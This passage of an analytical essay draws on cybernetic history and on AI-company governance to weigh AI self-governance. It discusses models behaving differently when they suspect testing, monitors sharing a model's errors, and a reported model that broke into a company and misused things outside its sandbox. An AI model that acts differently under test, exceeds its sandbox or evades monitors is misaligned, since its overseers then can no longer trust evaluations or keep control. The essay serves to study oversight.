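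The people whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check can therefore override it if enough of them agree. It would be much more useful in a dispute that divided the company than if nearly everyone there were enthusiastic about the same mistake. Having AI improve AI could be such a mistake. In Mowshowitz's reading, this is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic's research threshold is meant to warn of the same process.

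The Trust also acts slowly. Trustees can replace directors over time, but a decision about one model may take only days. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair since its main power is choosing directors.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Good internal checks produce records that can be used against the company in court. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a failed machine generally depends on whether somebody could have foreseen the risk and what precautions they took. A test report that describes the risk makes it much easier to prove that somebody could have foreseen it.

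Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw that will cause $100 million of harm. If the company never looked for the flaw, a court would make it pay 30% of the time. If it found the flaw and released the model anyway, it would have to pay 90% of the time. Testing would cost $1 million and repairing the flaw $50 million.

A company that knew about the flaw would repair it, because the $50 million repair is less than the $90 million it could expect to pay in damages. But before it knows whether the flaw exists, testing has an expected cost of $6 million: $1 million for the test plus a 10% chance of a $50 million repair. Not testing has an expected cost of $3 million, which is 10% × 30% × $100 million. So the company has a financial reason not to test.

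This argument is weaker where a company also fears for its reputation or wants to prevent harm for its own sake. Records can also help the company's defense by showing that it took precautions. Lawmakers could remove the incentive not to test by requiring the test, or by making deliberate ignorance as costly in court as knowledge. If the company had to pay 90% of the time even when it hadn't tested, not testing would cost it $9 million, so it would test.

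Legal risk can also make a company more candid. Misleading investors in a securities filing can be expensive, and Anthropic used such a filing to disclose that it had met its research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Industries have tried voluntary self-regulation before. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American chemical trade association created a program called Responsible Care. Its members promised to follow shared codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. In its first decade, the program didn't require anyone outside the industry to certify that members followed the codes, and members who fell short faced little risk of punishment.

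Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal government's inventory of toxic releases to follow chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, and compared member firms with nonmembers.

The members improved more slowly than the non-members. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because some firms will benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work. Their study was observational, so members may have differed from non-members in ways they couldn't measure, and it covered only emissions, though the program was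 supposed to improve other things too. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a signed promise as evidence of better conduct.

King and Lenox could check the promise only because American law made both members and non-members report their releases in a common format. AI companies have no equivalent inventory. California and New York require summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that neither state's law provides for independent verification or for handing over the underlying test data.

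### Auditors and resident evaluators

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary, but it adds outside auditors. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before those standards are settled. An auditor hired by the company also has a reason to please it, though METR's experience shows that an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access.

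Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. He would also have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most current checks concentrate on releases, a weakness that resident evaluators would address. Kwon and Casper point to the nuclear industry as a comparison, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives.

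On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic did this without waiting for a law, and the pause is stronger evidence of restraint than a promise would be. But Anthropic imposed the pause and can lift it, and pausing general release doesn't by itself stop the company from using new models in its own research.

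Amodei's proposal would also give the government, which is outside the company, the power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report from December. He has a point that large companies can often afford rules that would ruin smaller rivals, which is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules. But it doesn't make Anthropic a better judge of its own compliance.

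## Which lessons from the cybernetic record apply to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

A result from the history of cybernetics applies to AI only if its cause is still present. Chile's reports arrived late because the whole project depended on one shared mainframe, so the delays are no reason to expect the same from an AI agent. Soviet factory managers sent false reports because the ministries that read them also set the factories' targets, and something similar could easily happen with AI. Writers who have drawn lessons from this history mostly have not checked whether the causes are still present.

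### Medina's five lessons

In her 2015 article, Medina compared Cybersyn with "algorithmic regulation", a four-step proposal by the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Officials would decide what outcome they want, measure it in real time, use algorithms to adjust what the government does, and periodically check whether the algorithms are working. Cybersyn had versions of the first three steps, but the coup left little time for the fourth. That step matters most for self-governance because it is when somebody judges the regulator.

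Medina drew five lessons from the project:

| Lesson | Her evidence from Chile |
|---|---|
| The state matters | Allende's government wanted jobs and worker participation, so Beer designed for them |
| Older technologies have value | One mid-range mainframe and several hundred telex machines made a working network |
| Privacy protects freedom | Each factory sent at most a dozen figures a day and had time to solve its own problems |
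| People should understand and control the algorithms | Beer wanted workers to build the models of their own factories |
| Organizations need to change along with their technology | Beer complained that people saw Cybersyn as a set of technological fixes |

The third and fourth lessons rest partly on plans that Chile never carried out. In practice, officials saw the factories' warnings immediately, and engineers built the models. Medina says parts of her argument are speculative and that she was looking for constructive lessons, leaving a more critical analysis for later. Beer's plans may still have been good, but Chile provides no evidence that they work.

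The second lesson applies to AI too, since an old-fashioned spending limit would have caught the supermarket agent's mistake.

The privacy in the third lesson was partly accidental, since nobody in Chile could type or process much more data. An AI agent can read every message in a company, so somebody now has to limit its access deliberately. Medina describes openPDS, an MIT system that keeps a person's data in one place and answers specific requests. A music service would get the last ten songs someone played instead of their whole listening history. An AI assistant could likewise ask whether its user is free at three on Tuesday without reading the rest of the diary.

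The fourth lesson is harder to apply to AI. A worker who had built a model of a factory would have understood the model, but nobody writes the rules inside a neural network, and its developers can read them only in part. Citizens could still have a say in what an AI system is allowed to do.

### Morozov on power

Medina's first lesson is true but not very reassuring, because states differ. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, made a podcast about Cybersyn's engineers called *The Santiago Boys*. In an interview with Higgins (2023), *Why Chile's Santiago Boys launched Project Cybersyn*, he said the project has lessons for governments deciding how to regulate AI. His main lesson is about ownership. In *Cybersyn has much to teach us today*, Morozov (2023) argues that power determines which countries innovate, and he praises Allende for trying to nationalize ITT, the American telecommunications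 giant. He also claims that if the project had been able to continue, the world would not have "the political problem that is Silicon Valley", which is hard to believe because Chile had about 50 computers.

The *Santiago Boys media sheet* also points to an "uncanny similarity" between Cybersyn and Operation Condor, in which South American dictatorships, including Chile's after the coup, hunted down left-wing opponents. Both used telexes and computers. The Nation's *The Anti-Socialist Origins of Big Data* quotes a history of Condor in which the journalist John Dinges writes that member countries sent intelligence to a central data bank in Chile. An FBI agent had learned that the CIA gave computers to Chile's secret police, and presumed that the data bank used them. Uruguay's government used computers to classify all citizens by their "degree of dangerousness".

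Neither account shows that Condor reused Cybersyn's machines or software, and almost any organization working across several countries in the 1970s would have wanted telexes. But the broader point is sound and applies to AI. Ashby had already shown that a good regulator gives control to whoever sets its target. An AI agent that can search a million messages for fraud could search them for dissent if someone changed its instructions. Unlike a telex machine, a trained model may refuse, but its developer decides what it should refuse and can retrain it.

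### Davies on decisions nobody answers for

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies is more concerned with decisions that have no identifiable owner. He takes up Beer's idea that an organization is itself an artificial intelligence and can make decisions that none of its members intended (Hachette UK, *The Unaccountability Machine*). Davies calls an arrangement that leaves nobody to blame an "accountability sink." In 1999, for example, the airline KLM discovered that 440 squirrels had traveled without the right paperwork, and airport staff put them into an industrial shredder. KLM expressed regret but maintained that its employees had acted "formally correctly" in following government instructions (New Statesman, *The end of accountability*, 2024).

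An accountability sink works by breaking a feedback loop. In an example from Working Library's *Unaccountability machine*, a hotel executive cuts the cleaning staff to save money. When a guest arrives and the room isn't ready, the clerk can offer only a voucher, and the guest's complaint never reaches the executive. Davies adds a rule that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it, so the clerk isn't accountable for the shortage of cleaners.

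AI could make these sinks much cheaper to run. Suppose the hotel replaces the clerk with an AI agent that can issue vouchers but can't hire cleaners. The agent is polite and available all night, but the executive still never hears from the guest. The cause is the same as it was with the clerk, so Davies's lesson applies directly.

Letting the agent hire cleaners would repair the loop, but under Davies's rule it would also make the agent accountable for staffing, because the agent could now change staffing. A Working Library adds to this rule the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's idea that accountability also requires explaining how a decision came about. This combined standard is better for AI, since current models' explanations of their own reasons are often unreliable. The hotel would therefore still need a person who hears the complaints and can overrule the agent.

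Davies opens his book with the much broader hypothesis that any modern organization will tend to restructure itself to reduce personal responsibility until a crisis results. According to the New Statesman, he quickly softens it. DeLong (2024), in *Unaccountability machine*, praises Davies's diagnosis but finds little in his book about how to fix the problem.

### Which causes are still present?

In all these projects, somebody outside the feedback loop chose the goals. This was partly for political reasons, since presidents, ministries and company owners already had the authority to set goals and kept it. It also follows from the theory, because a loop that compares a measurement with a reference value can't derive the reference value from the measurement. Both reasons also apply when a company builds an AI agent and a customer gives it a task.

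Training can also give a model tendencies that nobody chose. Nobody asked Mythos 5 to break into a real company, for example. An AI system may therefore pursue goals that people didn't give it. The cybernetic record also doesn't prove that a machine could never choose its own goals. Children get their first values from other people and later revise some of them. Feedback alone didn't make any of the historical systems self-governing, but this leaves open whether training could.

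A stronger lesson is that reports from those being judged are unreliable, though the reasons differ for companies and models. An AI company, like a Soviet factory, can gain more freedom by reporting good results. A model has no bonus to protect, but its training may have rewarded answers that looked successful, and it may be unable to report accurately what caused its behavior. A Soviet manager who hid 50 tonnes of steel knew where it was, so a ministry could have offered him an amnesty for revealing it. Offering a model an amnesty wouldn't help it report causes it can't identify. Both companies and models need to be checked with measurements that don't depend on their own reports.

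Beer's safeguard for the factories failed because the officials it was meant to restrain also ran it. Any AI company that can rewrite its own safety policy has the same problem. The problem is easier to avoid with AI agents, because engineers can put a safeguard where the agent can't change it. Chile couldn't afford a computer for each factory, but Shalizi notes in *Project Cybersyn* that the software would now run on a phone. Every factory manager could have a private warning system, and Shalizi finds it unclear why a factory would then need to share its data, unless somebody could usefully combine it with data from elsewhere.

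This solves the technical half of Chile's problem. An engineer could program the system to hide each warning from headquarters for four days, but an administrator at headquarters could reduce the delay to zero. The factory would be safe only if it controlled the delay. Similarly, keeping an AI agent's permissions on a separate server protects them from the agent but not from whoever runs the server.

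The fourth candidate lesson, that detecting a problem gives no power to fix it, applies much less to AI agents. Cyberstride could warn of a yarn shortage but couldn't supply any yarn. An agent with the right tools can restart a server or restore a database as soon as it finds the fault. DeLong lists this pairing of strong feedback with the capacity to act in time among Davies's main requirements for a healthy organization. The lesson still applies to people who check AI companies. METR could publish its finding that Anthropic's research had sped up, but it had no authority to slow the research down. Giving agents more power to act also adds risk, because an agent that misdiagnoses a fault can do damage that a printed warning couldn't.

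### The argument from biology

Beer based his model of organizations on the nervous system, and IBM named its autonomic computing program after the autonomic nervous system. Both comparisons attracted people well before anyone had tested whether organizations or computers designed this way ran better.

Some writers on AI still argue like this. In *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0*, Sheldrake and Scheffler (2026) propose software that regulates itself from within, combining people, language models and a new programming language called Varela. They compare the relationships between its parts to those between DNA and proteins, the cortex and the cerebellum, and the voluntary and autonomic nervous systems, and they compare the way it keeps some proposals and rejects others to an immune system. They call the paper a vision and say empirical evaluation is still under way.

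Their main argument is that an outside controller can observe only a system's outputs and always lags behind it, while a self-regulating system has direct access to its own states. They conclude that outside control "can never achieve" the same capacity, however sophisticated it becomes. This doesn't follow from Ashby's law, which concerns how many different responses a regulator has. A system may have complete information about a fault but no response that would correct it. The premise is also doubtful for AI, because developers can partly read a model's internal activity.

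Sheldrake and Scheffler add that nature solved this problem without external controls. But natural selection, which removes organisms that regulate themselves badly, is an external control. Bodies also fail to regulate themselves, as in cancer and autoimmune disease. Even in the proposed software, people provide what the paper calls "authoritative intent", so the software's main goals come from outside it.

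Biology is still a good source of ideas. Sheldrake and Scheffler mention search methods modeled on evolution and on ant colonies. Both methods proved useful by solving problems, and Varela will have to do the same.

### What modern computers change

Cyberstride's delays would disappear on modern equipment. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, examines a simulation that compares a computerized central planner with markets. Each simulated economy had 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner received estimates of consumer demand with an average error of about 3% and calculated how much every industry should produce. It used the economist Wassily Leontief's equation, which allows for the goods that industries use up themselves:

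x = Ax + d

Here d is what consumers want, x is total production, and A is a table of how much of each product goes into making one unit of every other. Suppose generating a megawatt-hour of electricity takes 0.4 tonnes of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes 0.5 megawatt-hours. If consumers want 40 tonnes of coal and 100 megawatt-hours, the economy must produce 100 tonnes and 150 megawatt-hours, because the power stations burn 60 tonnes and the mines use 50 megawatt-hours.

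In the simulated market, each firm belonged to one industry and produced more when it expected a higher profit. Prices rose when demand exceeded supply. A second version, the "meta-market", had smoother prices and more reserve supplies. A separate program scored all three systems on 11 kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution, under 25 different sets of weights:

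| Result (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss in five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand unmet in a simulated fuel crisis | 7.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The planner won in all 15 economies. Another program searched for shocks that would make the planner lose to the meta-market and found none, but it made only 18 attempts for each type of economy.

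Fernández Salguero nevertheless warns that this doesn't show planning is better, because the simulation favored the planner. It assigned firms to industries at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries had no firm, and no firm could move into them. The planner could supply every industry. It also gave priority to essential goods, which the market couldn't do, and the code fixed the planner's rights violations at zero.

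The result about computing is more trustworthy. The core calculation for 2,600 industries took less than a hundredth of a second, so the size of the calculation is no longer the main obstacle to planning an economy, but bad data is still a major one. If the mines in the example claimed to need 1 megawatt-hour per tonne instead of 0.5, the plan would call for 133 tonnes of coal and 233 megawatt-hours, and the computer would calculate this wasteful plan just as quickly.

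The simulated planner avoided this problem because it received the true table of inputs. In a separate test, participants exaggerated their needs by 15% to 140%. An audit caught 91% of the exaggerations, and lying almost never benefited the participant. But the auditor had a fairly accurate estimate of each participant's true needs that nobody could corrupt, and Soviet planners had no comparable estimate.

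The ten regions in the study supplied information but made no decisions. Despite its title, the study doesn't really test polycentric planning, in which local bodies make some of the decisions, so it can't show whether faster computers would have made Beer's mixture of local independence and central support work.

### What researchers can do with a model but not with a factory

Researchers can get better evidence about an AI model than anyone studying the VSM has ever had, because they can rerun the model's decisions under different conditions. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's decisions with different evidence and reminders, and learned which of these changes would have made it stop. Historians can't rerun the October 1972 strike without the telex network to see how many more deliveries would have failed.

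Developers can also retrain a model, whereas Zappos could only persuade its employees or pay them to leave. In Anthropic's tests, misuse of things outside the sandbox almost disappeared between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. A prediction of AI's progress based on the history of self-managing organizations would have been much too pessimistic.

But these advantages belong mainly to the developer. Anthropic, not Mythos 5, ran the replays and changed the training. The advantages are therefore good evidence that people can govern AI systems better than they governed factories, but weaker evidence that the systems can govern themselves.

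Copying a model also copies its mistakes. If one of 1,500 employees misreads a rule, a colleague may well read it correctly and object, but 1,500 copies of a model may all misread it the same way.

Thousands of tests can also mislead developers if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests out of ten, and breaks a rule in 1% of the tasks it believes are real but in none of those it suspects are tests. In 3,000 tests, its developers would see about three violations and estimate a rate of 0.1%, but in 3,000 real tasks there would be about 30. Running ten times as many tests would produce the same wrong estimate with more apparent precision. A factory manager can also tidy up for an inspection, but an inspector can arrive unannounced. Surprising a model is harder if it looks for signs of a test in every task.

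### When the monitor makes the same mistake

Someone who counts the compressors in a refrigerator factory is unlikely to make the same mistake as the manager who reported the number, but an AI model and its monitor are more likely to share an error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 openly available models from five families, giving pairs of models the same statements and measuring how often both accepted a false one.

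Suppose two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of false statements that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. If each model accepts 10% of false statements and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 1%. Gorbett and colleagues, using one method, found a correlation of 0.36 within model families, which would raise the overlap to 4.2%. The correlation across families was 0.26, which would give 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would give 2.0%.

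Mixing model families had a small and inconsistent measured benefit. It reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method, but by another the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using different underlying models, as Telukunta and colleagues advise, therefore offers less protection than it seems to, at least if the second model is less accurate.

Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity reduced joint acceptance of false statements from 13.3% to 9.1% because they were more accurate than the models' written answers. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, so the improvement did not come from more independent errors.

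Gorbett and colleagues also tried to detect shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They asked about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts only the false statement is consistent, so this check can't distinguish it from a model that is right. Classifiers trained on both statements often accepted only the false one.

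Supervising an agent through a long task differs from judging simple statements. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be even more correlated when one model checks another's writing. A monitor can still catch a great deal, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between a manager's report and a stock count.

### Can a few cases prove anything?

A supporter of AI self-governance could object that most of this history consists of a few old cases, one of which ended in a coup. The objection is a good one against claims about success rates. If projects like those in Chile, the Soviet Union and Uruguay shifted authority to local units 40% of the time, three in a row would fail about 22% of the time (0.6³). Beer worked on two of the three, so the cases weren't fully independent either. Famous failures also get more attention than dull successes. Soviet computers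 that controlled furnaces and other physical processes spread faster than those that managed factories, but historians have written much more about OGAS.

Some lessons don't depend on how often cybernetic projects succeeded. While Allende was still in power, Chilean officials received the factories' warnings early, so the coup can't explain why the safeguard failed. The Soviet ministries had two decades without a coup, and their managers still hid what they had. One clear case can refute the promise that better data will by itself make local units more independent.

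The coup is a stronger objection to claims about what a finished Cybersyn would have become, including hopeful ones such as Morozov's. The shortage of cases is also a reason for caution about using Beer's model as a guide to AI. Fletcher and Khan infer from it that very capable AI may emerge from nested viable systems, with models inside agents, agents inside platforms and platforms inside institutions. That could happen, but the history of organizations provides no more proof of it than of the opposite.
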